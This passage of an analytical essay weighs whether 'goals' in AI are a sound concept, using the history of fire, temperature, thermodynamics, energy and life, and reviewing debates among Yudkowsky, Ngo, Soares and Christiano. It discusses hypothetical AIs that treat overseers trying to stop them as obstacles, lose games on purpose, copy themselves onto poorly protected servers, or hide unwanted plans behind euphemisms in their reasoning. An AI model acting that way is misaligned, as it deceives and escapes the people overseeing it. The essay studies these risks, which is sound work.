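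In the discussion under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the previous few years and that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism, the view he had criticized. He said he would have to reread his essay to say how close. He also thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. When someone asked for a write-up of his reasons, he could offer only "the closest thing I have". His reversal does not tell us much about who is right.

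One participant in a debate about how to define goal-directedness took a position in between. They argued that we shouldn't expect a fundamental definition of agency, just as nobody has one for tables or democracy. They suggested treating agency as a loose cluster of traits and studying how the traits interact. Researchers could then look for traits that make an AI much more dangerous but only slightly more useful, and design training that prevents them. The person who started the debate agreed that a fundamental definition was too much to expect, but thought it more efficient to find a core concept first and then adapt it to AI.

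The comparison with democracy seems apt. People can learn true things about democracies by studying them, and most countries are easy to classify. But a general claim about democracies may depend on how a few borderline countries are classified, and an AI quite unlike any animal could be a borderline case of an agent. The proposal also assumes that the dangerous traits can be separated from the useful ones, which many pessimists deny.

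### Goal pursuit in animals and in AI

For animals, "goal pursuit" easily passes the test of low-effort prediction. Anyone can predict that a hungry dog will go to its bowl, but nobody could do so by tracing its nerve signals. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A dog that scratches at a door, barks and fetches its leash meets this condition if all three are ways of getting outside. A thermostat does not, because a one-line rule about temperature covers everything it does.

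People also tend to agree about whether an animal is pursuing something, but less about what it is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They see no general way to decide without exact definitions of the possible goals. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, but it would affect what the mouse does if somebody moved the cheese or fed the mouse beforehand.

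Interventions of this kind often work on animals. An animal changes its route if someone moves the food, and it searches less if someone feeds it first. Rajcic and Søgaard report that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set a higher standard, arguing that only strict laboratory tests can show intention in an animal and that approaching food is not enough. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. They take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. The concept of a goal can therefore work well for predicting and influencing an animal even if its brain has no separate representation of that goal.

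The informal concept of a goal also extends fairly well to new cases. A biologist who finds a new species of mammal can expect it to seek food and avoid predators, because it shares an evolutionary history and much of its anatomy with known mammals. There are limits, as with the wasp that inspected her burrow again every time someone moved her cricket.

The results for AI are more mixed. "It is trying to make the tests pass" is an easy and useful way to predict what a coding agent will do. But "it does what its latest instruction says" is equally short and predicts most of the same behavior, so it is unclear whether the concept of a goal adds anything. People agree that the agent is working on a bug, but they disagree about whether the underlying model has any goal apart from the instruction.

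Extension is the most doubtful, and the argument for catastrophe relies on it most. Language models do not share the ancestry or bodies that justify carrying a pattern over from one mammal to another. Pessimists may be right that training and difficult tasks produce goals much as evolution did, but they have to show this separately, because using the same word for both cases does not establish it.

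Changing an agent's instructions usually works, but it is much less clear whether anyone can find and change a lasting goal inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to predict which task a network had learned from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals. But these networks only sorted points into two groups and did not pursue anything, so the result is weak evidence about agents.

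Their broader conclusion is that any measure of goal-directedness reflects the observer's model as well as the system. Dennett could accept this, since his patterns also depend on observers, and still insist that some models predict behavior better than others. One of their examples raises a more serious difficulty. A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Wandering at random then looks the same as pursuing the black hole, so the mouse's behavior is no evidence of what it wants. Similarly, when an AI does what its user asked, it may be following the instruction or pursuing a lasting goal of its own that would have led to the same action. Observers can tell these apart only in situations where the instruction and the supposed goal favor different actions.

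## Scientific concepts that came before their precise theories

People tended fires for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone knew what burning was. Pessimists about AI argue that because people could reason correctly about fire, heat, energy and life before they could define them, people today can reason correctly about agency. They conclude that the lack of an agreed definition of "goal" does not justify ignoring the argument for catastrophe.

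The premise is true. How much follows from it depends on which conclusions people got right in the earlier cases and how far those conclusions went beyond what people had already observed.

### Fire, numbers and self-driving cars

Yudkowsky gave the fire example when the neuroscientist Sam Harris asked him on a podcast to define intelligence (*Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, MIRI transcript, 2018). He first observed that humans seem more competent than chimpanzees in much the same way that chimpanzees seem more competent than mice. He then imagined asking somebody a few centuries ago to define fire. A less wise person would call it one of the four elements, or the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. A wise person would call it "the sort of orangey bright hot stuff that comes out of wood" and leave the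 theory for later.

That advice is sensible, but Yudkowsky was talking about intelligence, and his equivalent description of it was only that humans can go to the Moon and mice can't. A little later he added, as his own view, that achieving goals means pushing the future toward outcomes one ranks higher. This is already a theory of what lies behind the competence, so it needs its own evidence, just as phlogiston did.

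The description of fire also has limits. It is enough to predict that a burning log will ignite the dry log beside it, but it doesn't help us understand the sun, which is bright and hot without burning. In the 1840s, the German physician Julius Robert Mayer calculated that a sun made of coal would burn out in roughly 5,000 years. No amount of experience with wood would have revealed that the sun, the biggest "fire" anyone had ever seen, was a different kind of thing.

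MIRI had defended loose definitions more fully in 2013. Several AI researchers had declined to forecast human-level AI because they thought the term was ill defined, and MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* replied that precision usually comes at the end of research. Mathematicians had no proper definition of "number" until the 20th century, and they used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant. The essay's main example is "self-driving car," a term people have used vaguely since the 1930s. Engineers made progress even though it was never clear whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, or one that drove itself for 98.2 percent of a trip across the United States in 1995.

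This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to discuss a subject until somebody defines it. But MIRI also grants that a term is useless if it carries no information. A footnote explains that the vagueness did little harm in this case because engineers had exact measures, such as accident rates and the share of time a car could drive unassisted, so they could see improvement without agreeing on what the word meant.

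### Temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied in detail how people learned to measure temperature long before they understood it. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every craftsman marked his thermometers by his own standard. A thermometer needs fixed points, which are things that always happen at the same temperature. The candidates people tried included the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still, according to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes on Chang's book of the same name.

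Boiling water was a better choice, but it doesn't always boil at the same temperature. The Swiss naturalist Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air was affecting his results, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The purified water boiled at 112.2°C. Later experimenters heated water to 200°C before it boiled. Water usually boils near 100°C because it contains air and sits in slightly rough or dirty vessels. Steam seemed more reliable, but the Scottish physicist John Aitken found around 1880 that its reliability depended on dust in the air. People had relied on a regularity for over a century without knowing what it depended on, and it failed when somebody removed the impurities.

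Thermometers filled with different liquids also gave different readings. At a temperature where a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26, although all three matched at 0 and 100. To find out which was right, an experimenter had to know how each liquid expanded with temperature, and measuring that required an accurate thermometer. De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Scientists could not settle this by theory. John Dalton argued from one theory of heat that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc thought, while René-Just Haüy argued from another that they were lower.

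Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by using as little theory as possible. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test, as the NYU notes show. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. But Regnault's air thermometers agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340°C, even when he filled them with air at different densities.

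Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For example, someone who has had one hand in hot water and the other in cold will feel lukewarm water as cool with the first hand and warm with the second. A simple instrument shows that the water has a single temperature, even though people first trusted such instruments because they mostly agreed with touch. Chang's own comparison, in the NYU notes on his later chapters, is with his scratched glasses, which he can see through well enough to notice the scratches.

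*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by a staff member of the AI evaluation group METR, argues that if instruments that work in different ways agree, they are probably responding to one underlying cause. The essay considers AI capability harder to measure than temperature, because the result depends on the choice of tasks, and it isn't clear whether to measure the network alone or with its supporting software. A footnote adds a caution suggested by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 that several instruments could agree without measuring one thing if two different properties go together throughout the range that people can observe.

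That caution applies to agency. In people and animals, skill at reaching goals goes together with hunger, fear and a wish to stay alive. Nobody can tell from those cases alone whether a machine with that skill would also have those traits, just as De Luc's contemporaries could not tell from ordinary water how airless water would behave.

### A true limit from a false theory

The most encouraging precedent for pessimists is the French military engineer Sadi Carnot, who discovered something true and very general about heat while holding a false view of what heat was. He and his peers thought it was caloric, which the American Physical Society's short history *June 12, 1824* (2009) describes as a weightless, invisible fluid. Steam engines were already in wide use, but in 1824 Carnot complained that people understood them very little and tried to improve them almost by chance. He wanted to know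 whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat.

Carnot compared an engine to a water wheel, driven by caloric that falls from a hot body to a cold one with none lost on the way. He then imagined a reversible engine, which could also run backward and use work to lift the caloric up again. Suppose a reversible engine gets 400 joules of work from a certain amount of falling caloric, and somebody claims to have an engine that gets 500. The better engine could use 400 joules to drive the reversible one backward. This would return all the caloric to the hot body with 100 joules of work left over, and the pair could repeat it forever. Carnot assumed that nobody can get work from nothing, so he concluded that no engine can beat a reversible one, and that steam therefore has no special advantage. The limit on the ratio of work to heat depends only on the two temperatures, as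 *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains.

Carnot could not write this limit as a simple formula, because nobody yet had an absolute scale of temperature. Later physicists found that

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature),

with both temperatures in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. For an engine that takes in heat at 500 K and gives it off at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/500 = 0.4, or 40 percent. Out of every 1,000 joules of heat, the engine can turn at most 400 into work, and the other 600 pass to the cold body.

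Carnot was therefore wrong to think that all the heat reaches the cold body, and his proof failed. Rudolf Clausius repaired it in 1850. Suppose the supposedly better engine has an efficiency of 50 percent. It needs only 800 joules of heat from the hot body to supply the 400 joules of work that drive the reversible engine backward. The reversible engine then delivers 1,000 joules to the hot body. This time no energy has come from nothing, but 200 joules of heat have moved from the cold body to the hot one with no other effect. Clausius made it a principle that this never happens. He later used the result to define entropy.

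The concept of a reversible engine is contradictory, as Norton (2022) points out in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*. The engine's parts have to be in perfect balance, where nothing changes, and yet go through a cycle of changes. So a good argument can rest on both a false theory and an incoherent concept, and most AI pessimists ask readers to accept less than that.

But Carnot's conclusion survived because it did not depend on the part he had wrong, though physicists took a quarter of a century to find that out. Carnot himself seems to have had doubts. In his unpublished writings, excerpted in the English edition of *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, he moved away from caloric toward the view that heat is motion. He also started from a strong premise, the impossibility of perpetual motion, since inventors had tried and failed for centuries to build perpetual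 motion machines.

### Energy

Physicists built the concept of energy from measurements by people who had quite different ideas of what they were measuring. In 1840 Mayer, a ship's doctor in the Dutch East Indies, noticed that the blood in sailors' veins was unusually red. He reasoned that the body burns less food to keep warm in a hot climate, and he came to think that heat and physical work draw on the same supply. In 1842 he used existing data on gases to estimate how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat. He calculated that the heat needed to warm a quantity of water by one degree Celsius could lift the same water about 365 meters, compared with the modern figure of about 427 meters.

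James Joule, an English brewer, measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat in several unrelated ways. In 1843, his experiments with an electric generator gave an average of 838 foot-pounds of work to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, and forcing water through narrow tubes gave 770. By 1850, stirring water with a paddle wheel had given him 772, which is within 1 percent of the modern value.

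Hermann von Helmholtz extended the idea in 1847 to mechanics, heat, electricity and magnetism. He called the conserved quantity *Kraft*, the ordinary German word for force, so a critic could fairly have accused him of equivocation. Physicists took years to separate force from energy, but the confusion eventually ended because a calculation that uses a force where it needs an energy gives the wrong number. Arguments about AI goals contain few such calculations, so a similar confusion could go unnoticed for much longer.

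Physicists made the concept of energy precise by finding formulas for a quantity whose total stays the same. They didn't need to say what energy is, and Richard Feynman told his students in the 1960s that physicists don't know.

### Life

Biologists still don't agree on a definition of life. A popular one, associated with NASA, is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Mules are a problem for such definitions because they are clearly alive but usually can't reproduce. Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba argued in *Defining "Life"* (2002) that better definitions would not help. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, people could describe water as clear, wet and good at dissolving things, but they could not have learned that water is H₂O by improving that list. Cleland and Chyba thought that scientists need a general theory of living systems, and that such a theory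 is hard to develop because all known life comes from a single origin on Earth.

In 2012, Edouard Machery argued that defining life is either impossible or pointless. If "life" is an everyday concept, it probably has no neat definition, since few everyday concepts do. If it is a scientific concept, evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and people who study artificial life will each define it to suit their own work, and there will be no grounds for choosing one definition over the others.

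Biology can proceed without settling what "life" means because so few of its results depend on the word. A virologist can find out how a virus copies itself without deciding whether it is alive. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter in an online book about AI, recommends deliberately replacing a disputed word with whatever one means by it. Two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there can ask instead whether the air vibrates and whether anybody hears anything, and their disagreement disappears.

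Replacing the word with a description of behavior also helps with "goal", but it settles less of the disagreement. If a pessimist says "the AI will keep finding ways around people who try to stop it" instead of "the AI will have goals", the claim is clearer, but critics still doubt it.

Cleland and Chyba's worry about having only one example is also awkward for pessimists. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that there are only two major data points for general optimization processes, natural selection and humans. These aren't independent, since natural selection produced humans. An astrobiologist in a similar position knows a great deal about life on Earth but has to be careful about claiming what life must be like elsewhere.

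### Useful concepts that referred to nothing

Phlogiston was also a useful concept that came before a precise theory. Chemists used it to explain why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold) and why heating certain ores with charcoal produces metal (the charcoal supplies phlogiston). In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley, who took hydrogen to be phlogiston, correctly predicted that it would turn a compound of lead back into the metal. But metals get heavier when they burn, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier weighed the gases as well as the solids and concluded that burning things take up oxygen, though he went on to list caloric, a supposed substance of heat, as a chemical element.

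Caloric had an even better record. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to derive the behavior of gases. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the amount of free caloric in each molecule. Laplace argued that

pressure = K₁ρ²c² and temperature = K₂ρc²,

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first by the second gives pressure = (K₁/K₂) × ρ × temperature. This is correct for most gases under ordinary conditions. But c has canceled out, so the result doesn't depend on how much caloric there is, and chemists could keep it after they gave up caloric.

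Other results did depend on it. Some caloric theorists thought they could calculate the temperature of a body that had no caloric left. Dalton put this absolute zero at about 6,000 degrees Fahrenheit below the freezing point of water, roughly twelve times the correct figure. The theory worked for gases in a laboratory but failed badly when people used it to estimate an extreme that nobody had come near.

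Many physiologists believed in a vital force that only living things had. Helmholtz objected that an animal with such a force would be a perpetual motion machine, since it could do work without using anything up. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber for measuring heat, and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy in their food to within about 1 percent, so the food accounted for their energy without a vital force.

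In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing, including the theories of phlogiston, caloric, vital force, the humors of ancient medicine and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He guessed that for every successful theory that we still think refers to something real, there were half a dozen that we think don't. Laudan was attacking the general view that a theory's success shows its terms refer to real things. Pessimists about AI come close to that view when they argue that talk of goals must be tracking something because it predicts so well.

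Defenders of scientific realism, such as Stathis Psillos, have answered that the old theories succeeded because of the parts that scientists later kept. Laplace's gas law is a good example. This reply is probably right about many of the cases on Laudan's list, but it is less useful to someone who has to use a concept now. Laplace could not have known in 1821 which parts of his theory would survive, but he could have noticed that c canceled. Similarly, a pessimist today can ask which conclusions would change if AI turned out not to search through outcomes.

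### The survivors and the problem of hindsight

An obvious objection to the argument from precedent is that its supporters choose examples, such as fire and heat, already knowing that precise theories followed. A chemist defending loose concepts in 1770 could also have cited phlogiston, which chemists later abandoned.

Pessimists have a fairly good answer, which is that the theories meant to explain the phenomena failed while the everyday concepts survived. Scientists gave up phlogiston, caloric and vital force but kept the concepts "fire", "hot" and "alive". For the same reason, Yudkowsky advises describing how a thing looks before explaining it.

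An everyday concept can also fail by grouping together conditions that have different causes. Fevers were real, and doctors rarely disagreed about whether a patient had one, but they could not safely assume that a treatment for one fever would work on another. In the 17th century they learned that the bark of the cinchona tree cured some fevers and did nothing for others. The bark contains quinine, which works against malaria, and most fevers have other causes.

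The word "goal" can be used to describe behavior or to state a theory about what produces it. Soares's behaviorist sense of wanting is a description, like "fire" or "fever", and later science is very unlikely to show that nothing ever wanted anything in that sense. The claim that a capable AI will have an internal consequentialist structure that carries over to situations unlike its training is a theory, so the good track record of descriptions doesn't support it.

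Measurement helped some concepts last because the results could contradict the people who made the measurements. Lavoisier's scales, Regnault's mismatched thermometers and Rubner's experiments with dogs all gave results that somebody had reason not to want. But caloric theorists also measured constantly, so measurement alone doesn't explain why some concepts lasted and others failed. The concepts that lasted were also applied to many cases, under conditions that people deliberately varied, and their users changed them when they failed.

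The concept of agency does well on the second point when applied to animals, and less well when applied to AI. The main difficulty is correction. In their first 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Yudkowsky's belief that people must get certain dangerous steps right on the first try, because a single mistake would kill everyone. If he is right, the process of correction that made temperature and energy trustworthy concepts will not be available when it matters most. That is a good reason to be cautious, and also to be less sure of any detailed forecast about such AI systems, including his, since nobody can have corrected it against the cases it describes.

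### Perpetual motion machines

Pessimists also use thermodynamics to dismiss plans for making AI safe. Yudkowsky told Ngo that whenever he talks people out of one perpetual motion machine, they invent a more complicated one. He meant people who hope to build an AI that is very good at achieving things but lacks the dangerous structure. When they point out that their AI wouldn't use the explicit formulas for weighing outcomes, he compares them to an inventor who asks why his engine should obey the laws of thermodynamics when it isn't a textbook Carnot engine.

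He made a similar comparison in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay about handing safety research over to AI systems. He asked how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. He suspects that a long proposal that doesn't explain its trick at the start has become too complicated for its inventor to keep track of how the conservation laws apply. The essay's author replied that developers could, for example, train an AI to simulate an expert working for three months, use copies of it to help build one that simulates six months of work, and so on up to decades.

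Yudkowsky's question is fair, and the author agreed that human approval alone would not be enough of a training signal. But physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine by calculating a limit, and nobody can yet do that for a safety plan. If an inventor claims to get 450 joules of work from every 1,000 joules of heat, using only a hot body at 500 K and a cold one at 300 K, the claim is false whatever the machine's design, because the limit is 400 joules. No engine has exceeded such a limit in nearly two centuries. The principle behind Yudkowsky's question is roughly that training can't reliably produce answers that nobody can check. No one has quantified this principle or shown how far an AI could generalize from answers that people can check to ones that they can't.

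Another participant compared the essay to a plan for a nuclear reactor that describes the cooling towers but leaves out how to stop the uranium from going critical. This seems a better comparison because the central step is still missing, but engineers may eventually supply it, as they did for reactors.

Yudkowsky has conceded much of this. When Ngo pressed him in 2021 for successful predictions from his theory, he replied that if this were thermodynamics they wouldn't be having the debate, because he would just say that nobody can build such a machine. With AI, he says that things look a certain way but people should watch for a "miracle", his word for a surprise that makes the problem easier. He put the chance that one would save humanity at under 10 percent, mostly because he thought people were unprepared to use it.

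Even an exact law supports a conclusion only if it applies to the case. Human muscle can turn about a quarter of the energy it uses into work. To match that, a heat engine that gave off its waste heat at 300 K would need a hot part at 400 K (127°C) or above. Muscles manage it at body temperature because they aren't heat engines, so Carnot's limit doesn't apply to them, although the second law of thermodynamics, from which the limit follows, still does. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem with one of Yudkowsky's older arguments. He had argued that AI could become far more capable by improving itself, but hadn't foreseen how much developers would gain just by training on more hardware. He regarded the argument as sound but about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that a forecast also requires the premise that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

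In 2025 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence reversed the comparison in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. He imagines carmakers in 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and suggests that companies investing in superintelligence today are making the same mistake. He hopes to support this with a theory that links information to entropy. The theory builds on Landauer's principle, that erasing information always gives off some heat. Lawrence acknowledges that much work remains and that he has probably misunderstood things and made mathematical errors.

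Landauer's principle gives a numerical limit, but it doesn't help Lawrence much. At 300 K, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine running on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, could therefore erase up to roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits every second. Most estimates of how much computing a brain does are far lower, so the limit allows for machines that think much better than people. Lawrence would need some other law to rule out superintelligence, just as Yudkowsky would need one to rule out a safe version of it.

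## Whether useful cognition must pursue goals dangerously

Pessimists argue that a very capable AI without dangerous goals is unlikely, though they have no calculation that rules one out. Soares gave a short version of the argument in 2023. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had expected goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and that not wanting much and being bad at long projects were more or less the same fact. Combined with what Yudkowsky had told Ngo two years earlier, the argument has five premises.

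1. Hard tasks run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance, so a fixed plan or rulebook fails.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to keep redirecting its efforts toward some target.
3. A system that learns to do this in one domain can do it in others.
4. The target need not be the one its developers trained it toward.
5. People who try to correct or stop the system are then one more obstacle.

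The first two premises are nearly tautologies if "hard" and "target" are defined suitably. The argument for danger depends on the other three, especially the fifth, because a system can be very good at getting past obstacles without treating its users as obstacles.

### Obstacles that nobody can list

Yudkowsky objected that rulebooks would need an unmanageable number of entries, and Soares makes the same point about plans. Suppose a biologist runs 20 experiments in a row, each with 10 possible results, and the right next step always depends on the results so far. A complete plan would have to cover up to 10²⁰ sequences of results, but a biologist who thinks again after each experiment has to respond to only 20 results. Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a way of compressing plans. The short instruction "Do some science and digest the results" can replace the complete plan, but only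 if whoever follows it can reason.

He adds that choosing the next experiment is often the easy part. A surprising result may force the biologist to rethink the whole subject, and writing the full plan beforehand would require doing that rethinking for thousands of surprises that never happen.

Soares uses this to argue against the idea of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. If somebody asks it for a plan for a very hard project, he sees four possible outcomes. It may find no plan, or it may run out of time and memory. It may produce a plan that includes running a reasoner, which people then have to make safe. Or it may need a constant supply of new observations and answer with one action at a time, often one that nobody else understands. He thinks calling it an oracle in that last case only reassures people.

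Not every long task is like this. Soares also said AI was bad at writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to him, didn't see why that should be hard. An author can decide what will happen, write it down, and refer to the note while writing the earlier chapters. Nothing unexpected has to happen along the way. Engineers also remove obstacles ahead of time, so a factory robot can weld thousands of cars without changing its plan.

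We can therefore safely apply the premise to running a company or a research program, where most of the work is dealing with surprises, but it has little bearing on tasks that are long but involve few surprises.

### Returning to a target

Soares's second step is that a system can't reliably reach a target if each new obstacle diverts it toward a different one. It has to keep returning to the same target, which is wanting in his behaviorist sense. He said the connection felt almost tautological to him, and that an AI that mastered long tasks without acquiring more wants would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. But if wanting is just the ability to keep returning to a target, then learning that an AI wants things in this sense adds nothing to what we already knew from its success.

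Christiano's objection starts with a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" It isn't clear that this system wants X. One test is to ask it which action would produce the most Y. If it answers that equally well, it has a general skill at working out the effects of actions, which it applies to whatever question the user asks.

This objection still holds despite the point about compressed plans, since a user can ask again after every surprise. Another participant compared the arrangement to a company in which a manager cares about results years away and an employee thinks only about today's assignment. The company keeps returning to its long-term target, though the employee may not know what it is. Soares could answer that the employee's daily suggestions still have to be good enough to get the company there, so all the necessary skill is present.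 That seems right, but Christiano was asking about motive rather than skill.

Christiano accused Soares of a "semantic motte and bailey", defending a modest claim when challenged but relying on a bolder one the rest of the time. The modest claim, which Christiano accepted, is that a system that completes a long task must, as a whole, have kept steering toward completing it. The bolder claim is that the AI has preferences that its users can't easily change or test, and that it will undermine their safety measures to satisfy those preferences. He thought most of the argument's force came from switching between the two claims.

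A defender of Soares answered that whether an AI wants things is the first question and whether it can be controlled is a separate one, noting that Soares's title mentions only wanting, not hidden or uncontrollable wanting. He also agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, so premise 2 alone can't support premise 5. He thought people would be in a fairly good position if developers could keep an AI's written reasoning an accurate guide to its thinking up to human level and beyond. But he feared that further training would teach models to use euphemisms for plans their developers wouldn't like.

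In the agents of 2023, persistence came largely from software and prompts that engineers had written and could read, so there was little reason to expect it to serve a hidden goal. One of the critics conceded that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning instead. Developers have relied on reinforcement learning much more since then, so the concession matters more now.

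Christiano also asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things. Another participant offered a test Soares had described elsewhere, in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine ought to do, and see whether it came up with the indirect approaches that alignment researchers later invented. Soares had said that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially. It seems to test mainly originality, and a model could pass it in one session without meeting any obstacle in the outside world.

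Christiano also expected more powerful AI to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings is likely to end up wanting reward, or something that was correlated with reward throughout its training. On his account, this tendency grows with general competence, so each new language model provides some evidence about it, whether or not the model can complete long projects.

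### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky defends the third premise with an analogy to driving. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Training on red cars produces patterns that work for any car, so the system gains the ability to drive blue cars whether or not its developers want it to. Similarly, he thinks an AI that becomes good enough at science will have learned patterns that also work for manipulating people or taking control.

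He had some evidence that skills carry over this broadly. Humans design cars and prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping stone tools and dealing with one another. Years earlier, he had argued with Robin Hanson about whether AI would need separate training for each domain, and GPT-3 turned out to be more general than even he had predicted.

But the analogy is about ability, as Yudkowsky said. He allowed that developers could perhaps train a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, though they couldn't keep the ability from developing. So even if science and conquest are as close as red and blue cars, premise 3 is only about what an AI could do if it tried, not whether it will try.

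How far a skill carries over to other tasks also depends on how the system learned it. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human by searching through possible moves, and none of this helped it do anything else. In a later conversation, the writer Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky what AlphaGo lacked. Yudkowsky described some more dangerous Go players. One might lose on purpose because it had worked out that people play more games against an opponent they think they can beat. Another might copy itself onto poorly protected servers so that it could win more often. Both would need to understand something besides Go, but AlphaGo's search covers only the board. Yudkowsky told Ngo that even chipping handaxes has a deep connection to taking over the world, but only for someone who learns to do it in a very general way.

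Ngo argued that developers could build systems that understand a great deal but do very little. He thought people overestimate how closely the two are connected because they judge from humans. Evolution shaped humans to survive all day in a harsh environment among rivals, and each child had to learn about the world almost from scratch because so little knowledge fits in the genome. This favored creatures that pursue goals. Developers train AI on text and problems, which puts much less pressure on it to pursue goals. He said that as long as nobody knows how different abilities work, people will tend to group them together. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears might well assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

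Ngo's example was an AI scientist that developers train on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the results and still lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky replied that such limits may not hold. As he recalled, one language model was trained to handle about 380 tokens at a time and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten, and said he would be only a little surprised by a factor of a hundred. If a system trained on experiments lasting a few days can work for several months, such a limit doesn't offer much protection.

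Yudkowsky conceded that somebody could plausibly build a non-agentic system that proved theorems far better than any human. A program would direct the search through possible proofs, and a network that had memorized a huge number of patterns would suggest the steps. He wasn't sure it would work, but his understanding of intelligence didn't rule it out. He said that if a machine-checkable proof could somehow save the world, he would drop everything and work on that.

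Yudkowsky thought an AI that does science would be harder to make safe than one that proves theorems, for three reasons. Humans have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. An AI scientist must model the real world to form hypotheses about it. And it usually has to design experiments, which means searching for actions by their consequences. Ngo answered that these are matters of degree, and that an AI that studied data from a particle collider would need far less contact with the world than one that ran a company. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analyzed other people's data would be considerably less dangerous. But he could think of nothing it could do with that ability alone that would stop somebody else from building a more dangerous AI.

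That reply changes the subject somewhat. Whether useful cognition has to be dangerous is a question about minds, but Yudkowsky's answer also depends on his belief that only a drastic act can save humanity. Someone who expects AI to be useful in more ordinary ways, such as curing diseases, can accept his concession and reject his conclusion. But by late 2026 general-purpose language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics, so developers have not needed the narrow theorem prover the two men discussed and have little commercial reason to build one.

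### Which target the system acquires

Premise 4 is that an AI needs some target to do well on long tasks, but not necessarily the one its developers intended. Soares relies on the comparison with natural selection described earlier. He adds that the invention of birth control showed that humans had never been trying to leave as many descendants as possible.

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed a child whose parents punish stealing. The child could learn not to steal, or could learn not to get caught. Most children acquire at least some real aversion to stealing, and Alexander wondered why an AI wouldn't. Yudkowsky compared this to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather because they have a built-in response to cold. A species without that response won't grow thicker fur when put in the cold. Children likewise have built-in responses from which a conscience can develop, and he saw no reason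 why training a network would supply the same ones.

But he also described conditions under which training would produce the right behavior. The example was an AI that learns to play the video game Minecraft. If it trains in exactly the world where people will use it, and the score captures everything they care about, then any tendency that lowers the score will show up during training, and further training will remove it. The system might have many odd internal mechanisms and still do what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky objected that nothing important enough to protect humanity meets these conditions. So the premise is about situations that differ from training, and it weakens as training more closely resembles use.

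Ngo replied to the comparison with evolution that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them want it. Carlsmith develops this reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he published in November 2025, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to behave in any particular way, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. Carlsmith acknowledges that understanding honesty doesn't make a model honest, but it does mean that training can aim at a concept the model already has.

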